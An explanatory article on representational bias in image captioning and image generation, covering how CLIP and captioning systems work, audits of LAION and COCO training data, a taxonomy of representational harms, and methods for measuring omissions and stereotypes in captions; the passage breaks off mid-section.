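# Representational bias in image captioning and image generation, and how audits measure it

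## How machines describe and draw people, and what counts as representational bias

Image captioning is the automatic writing of a short text about a picture. In text-to-image generation, a user types a description and a model produces a matching picture. Representational bias is a pattern in which the captions or pictures leave out, add or get wrong certain things more often for one social group than for another, or for one culture's objects than for another's.

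Researchers look for such patterns with an audit, a systematic test of a system's outputs against a stated standard. Audits usually find omissions or distortions. An *omission* is something visible in the picture, or requested in the prompt, that is missing from the output. A *distortion* is something in the output that the picture or prompt does not support, or that the output shows wrongly. Captions and generated pictures go wrong in different ways, because a caption can mention only a little of what is in a picture, while a generated picture must include many details that the prompt did not mention. Knowing how the systems work helps in telling these errors apart.

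### From a picture to words

A captioning system is trained to write one short sentence about an image. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, describe it as two models run in sequence. A computer vision model turns the pixels into lists of numbers and, in some systems, into labels for the things shown. A language model then uses these to produce the caption word by word, with each new word depending on the ones before it. In their example, the caption for a photograph of a kitchen mentions only wooden cabinets and black appliances.

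Captions leave things out by design, because they are supposed to cover only the most salient content. The system learns what counts as salient from its training examples. COCO, a popular collection, pairs 123,287 photographs from the website Flickr with five captions each, written by paid online workers. Conceptual Captions has 3.3 million web images with the descriptions that were already attached to them. Training usually pushes the system towards the most probable wording, and Wang and colleagues note that this makes machine captions less varied than human ones. For example, many different photographs can get the same caption, "A person playing tennis."

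A vision-language model takes text as well as images and answers in free text. Chat assistants that accept photographs are of this kind. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out a common design with three parts:

1. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, one for each small patch. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical patch size.
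2. A small network, the projector, converts each of these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives the converted patches together with the user's question, as one sequence, and produces the answer.

Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $E$ for the encoder and $P$ for the projector. The model then draws each word $t_i$ of the answer from

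$$p\big(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\; q,\; P(E(x))\big).$$

The model predicts each word from the picture, the question and the words so far, and the language model's earlier training on text shapes all of these predictions. A fluent answer may therefore depend little on the picture. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* controls for this by running every test a second time with the same prompt and no picture, and reporting the difference in accuracy. Stereotypes can enter captions through the same mechanism. As Wang and colleagues point out, once a caption has begun with "A woman", the language model may continue it with whatever tends to follow those words, even if the vision model processed the picture correctly.

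### How CLIP matches pictures with text

Many of these systems get their vision encoder from a contrastive model, which is trained to tell matching pairs of images and texts from wrong ones. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, a list that started from the words occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so the collection leans towards the language and culture of that site.

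CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training goes in batches of $N$ pairs. For every image $i$ and every text $j$ in the batch, the program computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of their vectors, a number that is high when the vectors point the same way. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

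where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the image's own text scores well above all the other texts in the batch. The program computes the same quantity for each text against all the images, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders to bring the total down. Matching pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were right.

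This procedure only requires a text to fit its own image better than the other texts do, so "a doctor in a corridor" may be enough, even though it gives no detail about who the doctor is. This matters for audits that use image-text scores, which are automatic measures of how well an image and a text match. CLIPScore, a common one, is computed from the same cosine similarity. A high score is decent evidence that a caption belongs to a picture, but very weak evidence that the caption left out nothing important.

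### From words to a picture

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written prompt. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), finds the same three stages in nearly all current designs. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) is one example. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The central network starts from random noise in a compressed form of the image and removes the noise step by step, guided at each step by the prompt's vectors. *Lens* uses 20 steps by default. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. *Lens* also has a language model that first rewrites a vague request into a detailed prompt.

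An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The prompt "a doctor" does not specify gender, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show something for each. One picture of a male doctor is therefore little evidence of bias, since the prompt allows any of these choices. Measuring bias requires generating many pictures and comparing the proportions with a benchmark, such as parity or census figures.

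Smith and colleagues argue that bias can enter at every stage of image generation. If the text encoder places "doctor" close to "man", it passes a skewed prompt to the next stage. The central network can then exaggerate patterns in its training data, which is called bias amplification. In one test they cite, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training set but about 10% of those in the generated images. The compression stage may discard fine details such as particular skin tones or cultural artefacts, because it best preserves what was common in training. The claim about compression rests more on the system's design than on measurement.

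### Where the outputs end up

The oldest everyday use of image captioning is alt text, the written description attached to an image on a web page, which screen readers speak to blind users and search engines also read. In its survey of a million home pages, WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, found that 18.5% of images had no alt text. Facebook began generating descriptions in April 2016, when its software recognised around 100 concepts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining alt text*. By 2025, LinkedIn and Microsoft Office were also producing alt text automatically, as the American Foundation for the Blind (2025) observed. Google's screen reader for Android can describe images on request, and Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack* explains how owners of recent Pixel phones can have it do so automatically.

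Museums use the same technology for their catalogues. The Cleveland Museum of Art's *Making Art Accessible to All* describes a project to write AI-assisted descriptions for the main images of more than 68,000 objects. Sighted visitors depend on these descriptions too, because people search mainly with words. *Unlocking collections*, from New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, points out that a poorly described object is hard to find. AI also describes pictures that AI has generated. Adobe Research's *Adobe Firefly’s alt text* (2026) presents a feature that describes each picture as Adobe's generator produces it. The feature is meant for pictures that people use in presentations, articles and social media posts.

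Machine-written captions are also used, less visibly, to train later models. Microsoft's team trained the image generator *Lens* on 800 million images, with all the captions written by GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from OpenAI, at about 109 words each. The team used generated captions because alt text from the web is often short or wrong, and short captions tend to cover only the most salient object. In a comparison on 130 million images, a small generator trained on long captions beat one trained on brief captions and one trained on a mixture. But this approach also means that the generator learns from GPT-4.1's patterns of description. If GPT-4.1 regularly omits some feature of people's appearance, the generator gets few chances to learn which words go with it.

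### Representational harm and its types

When a bank denies people loans because of their race, scholars call it an allocational harm. Most early work on fairness in machine learning dealt with harms of this kind in jobs, credit and housing. Captioning systems and image generators seldom decide who gets such things, but they can portray a social group less favorably than others or leave it out entirely, which is called *representational harm*. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that this harm concerns the standing of a whole group, so it also affects members who never appeared in any of the pictures. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men may affect what people believe about who becomes a doctor, even though it doesn't deny any particular woman a job.

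Representational bias is not always clearly separate from the denial of a good. A blind person who gets worse descriptions of some photographs than of others is getting a worse service, which closely resembles such a denial. Wang and colleagues distinguish the people in the picture from the people who receive the caption, and study only those in the picture.

Katzman and colleagues developed their taxonomy of five categories for image tagging, in which a system attaches single words to a picture, but the taxonomy also applies to sentences.

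*Denying people the chance to identify themselves* means putting them in a category without asking them, as software does when it tags every face in a photo album as male or female. Katzman and colleagues class this as a harm to individuals that can bring about the other four types, while Wang and colleagues count it as the fifth type.

*Reifying social groups* means presenting them as natural categories with fixed, visible boundaries. The same gender tagger does this because it is built on the assumption that there are exactly two genders and that a face reveals which one a person has. This would be a problem even if everyone in the album had agreed to be tagged.

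*Stereotyping* means applying an oversimplified belief about a group, as when a system tags women doctors as nurses. Even accurate tags can stereotype. If a system tends to tag men by their professions and women by their appearance, the tags together reflect an old belief that men are valued for their work and women for their looks.

*Erasing* is the failure to recognise people, or things closely tied to their identity. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that does not apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs.

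*Demeaning* a group means portraying it as less worthy of respect. In a notorious case, Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people as "gorillas". A subtler example is tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume".

A remedy for one type in the taxonomy can make another worse. A developer who deletes all gender and race tags stops the system from reifying those groups but also erases them, so a photograph of suffragists marching is tagged only "people, walking, street". Katzman and colleagues think the choice should depend at least partly on how the system is used. A social media company may prefer to drop the tags, while the makers of a tool for blind users may judge that omitting them does more damage than an occasional wrong tag. Measuring the five types is a separate problem, and no single measure fully captures any of them.

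### When a missing detail is evidence

Take an invented photograph of a hospital corridor. A woman of about fifty, in a headscarf and a white coat, sits in a wheelchair and points at a tablet. Her badge reads "Consultant". A younger man in green scrubs holds the tablet, and his badge reads "Student nurse". Behind them are a trolley, a noticeboard, a fire extinguisher and a clock at ten past seven. Here are three possible captions:

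- Two people look at a tablet in a hospital corridor.
- A consultant in a wheelchair points at a tablet that a student nurse is holding.
- A doctor shows a tablet to a nurse in a headscarf.

The caption about the doctor and the nurse in a headscarf contains a distortion, because it swaps the two jobs. The other two captions are true. All three omit the clock, the trolley and the fire extinguisher, and nobody objects to that. "Two people look at a tablet" also omits the wheelchair, the headscarf, both jobs and both genders. One caption isn't enough to tell whether those omissions are bias, because the system may describe every pair of people as "two people".

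Longer descriptions still leave things out, and their length can make them less useful. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles*, reports on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, an app that describes pictures for blind people. In the study, the app often gave users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they needed.

An omission becomes evidence of bias in two situations, one of which is when it happens systematically more often for one group than for another. Suppose an auditor collects 100 photographs of male consultants and 100 of female consultants, similarly framed and with the badge equally legible. The captions give the job for 70 of the men and 45 of the women. Any one of the 55 captions that omit a woman's job is defensible, but the 25-point gap is harder to defend. This comparison depends on the detail being equally visible in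 both sets. If photographers tend to stand further back from one group, the captions may differ for that reason alone.

This kind of comparison needs a detail that both groups have. Auditors can't use it for mentions of wheelchairs, for example, because only one group uses them. When a detail belongs mostly to one group, auditors can look for a counterpart instead. Katzman and colleagues suggest checking whether a tagging system that has a tag for the Bible also has tags for the Quran and the Torah.

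Otherwise, the omission has to be judged against a stated standard, which depends on the use. WebAIM's *Alternative Text* illustrates this with a portrait of the astronaut Ellen Ochoa. Next to a paragraph about her career, the recommended alt text is "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa". If a visible caption already gives her name and profession, the recommended alt text is empty. A museum may set a different rule. *Responsible use of AI in the collection*, from Nasjonalmuseet, Norway's national museum, limits descriptions to what an observer can see and excludes guesses about meaning. For an image generator, the prompt is the standard. If a user asks for a consultant in a wheelchair and gets one standing up, that single picture is a failure, but it takes many pictures to show that the generator omits wheelchairs more often than, say, bicycles.

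### Perceived labels

To compare groups, an auditor has to sort pictures of people by group. A Flickr photograph doesn't come with a record of how the person in it identifies, and a person in a generated image has no identity to record. Audits therefore use *perceived labels*, which are the gender, race or skin tone that an onlooker or a classifier assigns. Wang and colleagues reused labels that other researchers had collected for COCO, which classify the largest person in each photograph as male or female and as having lighter or darker skin. Generated images are often labelled automatically. Smith and colleagues find that auditors commonly run pretrained classifiers on them, typically with two genders and six skin tones.

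Audits can reasonably sort people by how they look to others, because a captioning system has only the pixels to go on, so if it treats people differently, it does so based on how they look. An audit with perceived labels can support the claim that captions differ between people perceived as men and people perceived as women. It gives weaker support to claims about men and women themselves, and no support to claims about people who are neither.

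A dataset with only two gender labels mislabels every non-binary person in it. The audit then counts captions of that person towards the wrong group, and does not measure how the system treats non-binary people. Labelling people this way denies them the chance to identify themselves and erases some of them, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a harm in its own right. The problem extends to the word lists that audits use to find mentions of people. Their list relied on WordNet, a dictionary database that does not include "non-binary" or "genderqueer".

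Wrong labels also distort an audit's results. If 10% of each of two equally large groups carry the other group's label, and the mistakes are unrelated to the captions, the audit measures a true gap of 20 points as 16. Understating the gap in this way is tolerable, but errors are worse when the labeller and the system rely on the same cue. If an onlooker labels a woman with cropped hair as male and the system's caption calls her "a man", the audit counts the caption as correct. The same could happen with generated images, since some generators use CLIP to encode the prompt and some audits use CLIP to label the images, so the same associations may influence both. Katzman and colleagues give an example of this problem in which a system appears to apply gender tags perfectly, something they note is impossible.

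## What training captions say about people and what they leave out

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 414 million pictures from the web, each with its alt text. An open-source group built it as a substitute for CLIP's training data, which OpenAI had kept private. *LAION-400M* (2021), the paper announcing the collection, describes the work as a community effort. Several models in OpenCLIP, a family of public CLIP-type models, were trained on LAION-400M, and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of its larger successor, LAION-5B.

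The group took its pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used CLIP to filter them, dropping every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3. This removes text unrelated to its picture but keeps text that matches an obscene picture. In the month of the release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021, *Multimodal datasets*) typed ordinary words such as "aunty", "Asian" and "big" into the collection's search page and got pornography, some of it showing rape.

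A search tool can return bad results from a decent collection, so the researchers also searched the alt text directly. Of the 37,769 entries containing "Latina", 28% had a word from a short list of mostly sexual terms in the text or the web address. For "Desi", a word for South Asian people, the figure was 34%. These percentages could be much too high, because the list included "hot", which a plain string search also finds inside "photo" and "hotel". However, the pictures the researchers saw confirm that the collection contained sexual material.

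### Who is in the pictures

Searching for a few words can't show what the whole dataset contains. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore set out to label every person in the dataset. LAION distributes links to images rather than the images themselves, and some links no longer worked, but the researchers recovered about 91% of the image-text pairs.

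An object detector drew a box around each person. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time. That left almost 200 million boxes in 108 million images, too many to label by hand. Three small vision-language models each sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear", and all three agreed on about 73% of them. The team trained a classifier mostly on these boxes and ran it on the whole collection.

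The classifier was right on 97.2% of the test boxes. This overstates its accuracy, since nearly all the test boxes were clear enough for three models to agree on, and the label they agreed on was counted as correct. Comparisons with human labels are more informative. The classifier matched them 95% of the time on one collection and 90% on another, where Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about a tenth of the human labels are wrong.

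The 95% comes from an earlier, much smaller version of the same work. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to label the perceived gender, ethnicity and skin tone of 35,347 people in Conceptual Captions, with three workers for each person. All three workers agreed on gender for 92.5% of the people, on ethnicity for only 51%, and on skin tone, using a six-step scale, for 27%.

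This makes the race and ethnicity labels in LAION-400M the weaker part of the study. Girrbach and colleagues used seven categories. They gathered people from pictures whose alt text named a country or an ethnic group, and kept those whom all three models put in the category the text suggested. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" and 2.7% of the candidates for "Latino", so the classifier learned "Latino" from the few people whom all three models labeled that way. Its 87% accuracy is again mostly accuracy on clear cases.

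By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier detected no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes. It labelled 28% as White, about four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half of the people with a race or ethnicity label are therefore White. Garcia and colleagues had found wider gaps in Conceptual Captions, where 64% of the people were men and 62.5% were White. They counted 13,651 White men and 823 Black women. The difference between lighter and darker skin was also larger there than in the hand-captioned COCO photographs, at 64 points against 53.

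Whether a group is under-represented depends on the reference distribution. Parity is a natural choice for gender, but for ethnicity the answer depends on which population is used for comparison. Girrbach and colleagues counted country names in the alt text and found about 602,000 pictures of people for India and 603,000 for the United States, although India has about four times as many inhabitants. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia also have low counts relative to their populations, as one would expect in a collection of mainly English captions.

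### Which words go with which people

Girrbach and colleagues next searched the alt text for 63 words connected with crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". For each group they compared its share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share among pictures with a crime word}}{\text{share overall}} - 1.$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 means that the group's share doubles. $\Delta$ was 0.57 for men. It was 2.06 for people labelled Middle Eastern, so their share tripled, 0.51 for Black people, and −0.22 for White and East Asian people.

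The alt text describes the whole picture, and these numbers count police officers, lawyers and victims as well as suspects, so they do not show that the captions call those people criminals. Some of the words, such as "battery", are also ambiguous. But a contrastive model also receives only a picture and a text, with nothing to mark which person the word "terrorist" refers to, so it can learn the association from accurately captioned news photographs.

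The tone of the captions differs too. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. Which sex gets the worse captions depends on the measure, though. A hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions of women, largely because it reacts to pornographic text.

Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each person, then looked for topics that appeared with a group more often than chance would predict. Black men were associated with basketball, football and assault, Middle Eastern men with Islam, weapons and the military, and Southeast Asian women with markets and fruit. White people were associated with ageing, pregnancy and flowers. These topics could apply to anyone, and the researchers interpret this as evidence that White people are the default in the collection.

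The topic results deserve more caution than the word counts because they come from machine-written descriptions, which mix the content of the pictures with the tendencies of the describing model. The method also produces odd matches. Curling, the ice sport, ranks second for Black women, presumably because the descriptions mention curly hair. And since the ethnicity classifier was trained on pictures whose alt text named countries and peoples, it is unsurprising that regional religions and sports ranked highest.

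### How well the data predict the model

Girrbach and colleagues report that 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion can be predicted from the training data. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take a long list of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and keep those found in at least 100 captions. The main list had 2,261 such words.
2. For each word $c$, find the captions that contain it and whose pictures show only women or only men. Let $f_c$ be the share with women. If "sailor" had 1,000 such pictures and 150 showed women, $f_c$ would be 0.15.
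3. Measure the model's association for the same word. For CLIP, take a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men. Let $\bar s_W$ and $\bar s_M$ be the word's average cosine similarity to the women and to the men, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures together. Then compute

$$d_c = \frac{\bar s_W-\bar s_M}{\sigma}.$$

A positive $d_c$ means CLIP places the word closer to the women. For Stable Diffusion, the audit generates up to 500 pictures of "a sailor", aiming for 100 that show exactly one person of clear gender, and calculates the share of women.

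4. Draw the best straight line $\hat d_c = a + b f_c$ through all the words and compute

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_c (d_c-\hat d_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c-\bar d)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of $d_c$. $R^2$ is 1 if every word lies on the line and 0 if the line is no better than guessing the average.

$R^2$ was 0.71 for CLIP with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with pictures from two other sources. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. $R^2$ was lower for a second word list with more general terms. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not White.

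The 60–70% measures variation between words, not the amount of bias. If a generator drew women exactly 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the training data for every word, all the words would lie on one line and $R^2$ would be 1, even though the model had made every occupation more male. Stable Diffusion does something similar, generating mostly men for many words whose training pictures show mostly women.

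A good fit also doesn't establish that the counted pictures caused the bias, because nobody in this study changed the data and retrained a model. Words associated with men in LAION-400M are associated with men in most other places too, so almost any large web collection might have predicted the models' bias about as well. The Stable Diffusion result hints at this, since those versions learned from subsets of LAION-5B, while the counts come from LAION-400M. There is also some circularity, because CLIP scores determined which pairs entered the collection and may have favoured pairs that matched CLIP's own associations.

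The unexplained 30–40% is no easier to interpret. Some of it may come from indirect links, where a word rarely appears with men but often appears with another word that is more often paired with men. Some may come from training, and some is probably noise. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three points more.

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind changed the training data to test whether the data cause bias. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, using a billion image-text pairs for each model in their main comparison. Some models were trained on the original data and others on a version in which men and women were equally common and gender was unrelated to occupation. Balancing the data made the models less likely to guess "man" for pictures with no evidence of gender and weakened the links between gender and occupations,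 which shows that the data cause part of the bias.

But balancing the data did not remove the link between occupations and gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that a model may still connect pilots with men because a cockpit looks like machinery, if machinery is associated with men elsewhere in the data. Balancing such indirect cues as well reduced the general preference for "man" but left the occupational links worse than simple balancing had, probably because the program could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

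### What people don't write down

All these counts depend on what caption writers chose to mention. A photograph of nurses captioned "Happy Friday from the team!" adds nothing to the count for "nurse". People tend to leave out what seems obvious or beside the point, a habit called *reporting bias*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this bias affects models.

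Kamath and colleagues start from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers follow unspoken rules to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than the listener needs. From this they derive four predictions about captions. People will rarely count, because "six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" and hardly anyone needs the number. They will rarely write that something is absent, such as parrots in a picture of a dog and a cat, because nobody has asked about it. They will avoid "left of", because it gives one object undue prominence and leaves it unclear whose left is meant. And they will not write that a thrown ball is about to fall, because readers already know that.

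To check this, they searched several training sets for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 matches per skill in each set to count how many described the picture ("jeans under $25" does not). To test models, they built multiple-choice tests in which the model picks the right caption for an image. The table gives their results for LAION-2B (the two-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B) and for five sizes of OpenCLIP model.

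| Skill | Captions with a keyword | Captions that really use the skill (estimate) | OpenCLIP accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.3% | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Time | 0.9% | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions. The keyword list is short and omits the negation words "without" and "no", so the true shares may be somewhat higher, but they would still be small.

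The score for negation is worse than guessing. Each question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", and three of them deny something that is true of the object, so a model that ignores "not" tends to pick one of those three. CLIP's training seldom corrects this because the rest of the caption is usually enough to match it to the image.

Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, amount of data and length of training. More computation did not improve accuracy on space and time, and errors on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The pictures in the counting test came from LAION, so the models may have seen them before. Adding translated captions from other languages to one small model lowered its scores on everything except negation.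 Kamath and colleagues conclude from this that speakers of all languages leave out the same things, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

The experiments don't fully support the title. They are good evidence that more alt text of the same kind does little for CLIP-type models. But vision-language models that answer in free text did far better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 98% on space, 97% on time, 88% on counting and 65% on negation, and much stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better captions.

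The best evidence that habit is the cause comes from an experiment in which Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to time. When people were asked for all four kinds of information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. When people were asked only for longer captions, of at least 50 words, they counted and located things about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions collected this way contained a negation or a reference to time.

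Writers may also mention a person's skin colour or wheelchair only when it strikes them as unusual. That would fit Grice's rules, but Kamath and colleagues did not test it.

Better captions may help models, but the direct evidence is limited. Kamath and colleagues further trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. That difference is about 19 of the 507 test pictures. The counting examples also came from an existing set of questions and answers, not from captions written under the new instructions.

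Captions written by a model have the same problem. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training text came from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the training text, but in the hand check only about half of these were real and correct counts. GPT-4 also sometimes wrote "left of" for things on the right. Negation and time stayed rare, at 1.4% and 0.6%, because GPT-4 was asked for counts and positions but not for negation or time.

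## Captions of everyday photographs: measuring five kinds of harm

People seem to mention skin colour mainly when it strikes them as unusual. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, searched COCO's training captions for racial terms. They estimated that caption writers gave the race of 0.54% of the people who looked Black and 0.03% of those who looked white. When writers called someone white, 27% of the time they were also describing a person of another race in the same caption. The captions also contained 1,691 instances of profane language, some of them racist, sexist or homophobic slurs.

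This complicates any audit of a captioning system, because the system learned from such captions and auditors usually treat the same kind of captions as correct answers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a system's captions with several references instead of one. Their approach is the founding method for measuring separate types of representational harm in captions. They tested VinVL, which led the COCO leaderboard at the time but is now old, so its scores matter less than the method used to obtain them.

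### Guessed gender

Earlier researchers mostly checked whether captions got people's gender right. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested a captioning system on COCO photographs of men and women. It described 34% of the women as men and 4% of the men as women. Much of this error came from guessing gender from the surroundings. Of the captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans used a male word, compared with 81% of the system's.

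Training the system on equal numbers of men and women barely helped. Burns and colleagues then built a system called Equalizer, which adds two penalties during training. The first uses copies of the photographs in which a flat colour covers the person, and it penalizes any difference between the system's probabilities for "man" and "woman", since nothing visible should favour either. The second uses the original photographs and pushes the system to prefer the right word clearly, while leaving it free to write "person". Equalizer called 13% of the women men and used neutral words for about a third of all the people.

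These error rates depend on gender labels taken from the human-written captions. A photograph counted as showing a woman if at least one of its five captions included "woman" and none included "man". But Burns and colleagues point out that caption writers may guess "man" for a snowboarder whose clothes hide any sign of gender, and a system that makes the same guess then counts as correct.

Zhao and colleagues instead had three crowd workers look at the photographs and judge the gender and skin tone of each of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO images. They then compared these labels with 5,413 labels taken from captions. The labels agreed on 66% of the photographs and contradicted each other on 1.4%. The other 32% could not reliably be given a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the photograph showed both men and women. Caption-based labels are therefore seldom plainly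 wrong, but they often lack a good basis.

The new labels also made it possible to study skin tone, although there were few people with darker skin. About 61% of the people had lighter skin and 8% had darker skin. Only 226 photographs mainly showed a woman with darker skin.

Newer models seldom get gender wrong in clear photographs. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, had six open vision-language models caption COCO photographs that each showed one person with an unambiguous gender label. Every model's error rates for men and women were within two percentage points of each other. This is a lenient test, because captions with neutral words count as correct. The same models did much worse when they had to choose between "his" and "her" for people in photographs of occupations. One model's error rate was 45 points higher for women, and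 another's was 36 points higher for men. A small gap in captions therefore does not show that a model has stopped associating jobs with gender.

### Four stages of description

Wang and colleagues ran VinVL on 17,360 photographs from COCO and 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions. For each COCO photograph they had four descriptions:

1. Human labels, which list the objects in the photograph, their attributes and the relationships between them.
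2. System labels, which VinVL's vision model produces before any caption exists.
3. Human captions, five for each photograph.
4. The system caption, which VinVL's language model writes.

A fault in the system caption can have different sources, and comparing it with each of the other stages narrows them down.

| Stage treated as correct | Possible sources of a fault in the system caption |
|---|---|
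| Human labels | The human captions or any part of the system |
| System labels | The human captions or the language model |
| Human captions | The system |

Suppose a photograph shows a woman holding a paintbrush, and the system caption omits the paintbrush but the system labels include it. The vision model must have detected it. If the human captions mention the paintbrush, people thought it worth mentioning, and the language model is the likely source of the omission. If the human captions also omit it, VinVL may have learned from human captions to leave out paintbrushes held by women. This assumes that the captions of the test photographs resemble those VinVL was trained on, which is plausible for COCO.

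To compare sentences with labels, a program breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relationships and pools the five human captions. It then replaces each word with its most common meaning in WordNet, which is sometimes the wrong one. For example, the most common meaning of "controller" is an accountant, so the program treats a video game controller as a person.

Conceptual Captions has no human labels, so the human captions must serve as the reference. As a result, any fault VinVL shares with the human caption of an image is not counted.

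### Words the picture does not support

To look for stereotypes, Wang and colleagues first collected words in the captions that the picture did not support. Some name things nobody can see in a photograph, such as a person's occupation. Some are more specific than the labels, such as "apple" where the label is "fruit". Others name things that a photograph could show but that are missing from this one.

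By this count, 11,328 of the COCO captions, or 65%, contain at least one unsupported word. For Conceptual Captions the figure is 79%. Both figures are upper bounds and are probably far too high. In most of the COCO cases, the caption names an object missing from the human labels, but the labels are incomplete, so many of those objects may be in the photograph. WordNet also treats "street" as a kind of "road" and "couple" as a kind of "group", so the program flags a caption that says "street" where the label says "road".

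Even a real error need not involve a stereotype. Wang and colleagues therefore used a formula to pick out the errors most worth a person's time. For a word $w$ they compute

$$c(w)=\max_{g}\big[P(g,w)-P(g)\,P(w)\big],$$

where $g$ runs over the social groups. If a word had nothing to do with a group, the probability of finding both together would equal the product of their separate probabilities, and the difference would be zero. They keep words with a score above 0.005.

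In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs, 3,000 show women and 7,000 show men. If a word were unrelated to gender, 30% of the photographs with that word in their captions would show women.

| Word | Photographs | With women | Expected with women | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baby | 400 | 200 | 120 | 0.0080 | Yes |
| apple | 200 | 65 | 60 | 0.0005 | No |
| lipstick | 40 | 40 | 12 | 0.0028 | No |

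For "baby", the score is (200 − 120)/10,000. The remaining words are ranked by how often captions wrongly include them, because a repeated error is more likely than a single one to reflect a stereotype. A person then has to judge the top-ranked cases.

"Lipstick" fails even though it appears only with women. The score can't exceed $P(w)$, so a word found in fewer than 0.5% of the photographs can't pass, however closely it is tied to one group. The formula finds common associations well but can miss rare, harmful ones. Wang and colleagues check for weapons separately, and one of their examples of a stereotype is a caption that wrongly adds a gun to a picture of a Black person.

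The formula also assumes that words correlated with a group are more likely to reflect stereotypes about it, and that errors that reflect stereotypes are the ones to worry about. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the second assumption. Errors in image search results felt more harmful to participants, especially women, when they reinforced a gender stereotype. But some errors that went against a stereotype felt more harmful to men, and the formula isn't designed to find those.

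### Things and people left unmentioned

A caption can also stereotype people through its choice of true details. Wang and colleagues examined this for the 500 most common types of object. For ties, they took the photographs that show a tie according to the human labels and checked whether VinVL's caption mentioned it. They then fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\beta_k x_k+\gamma g,$$

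where $p$ is the probability that the caption mentions the tie. The $x_k$ are the sizes and positions of all 500 types of object, and $g$ is 1 if the largest person is labelled female and 0 if male. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures the difference between women and men when the objects have the same sizes and positions. If $\gamma$ were −0.5, for instance, a tie with a 60% chance of a mention in a photograph of a man would have a 48% chance in a similar photograph of a woman.

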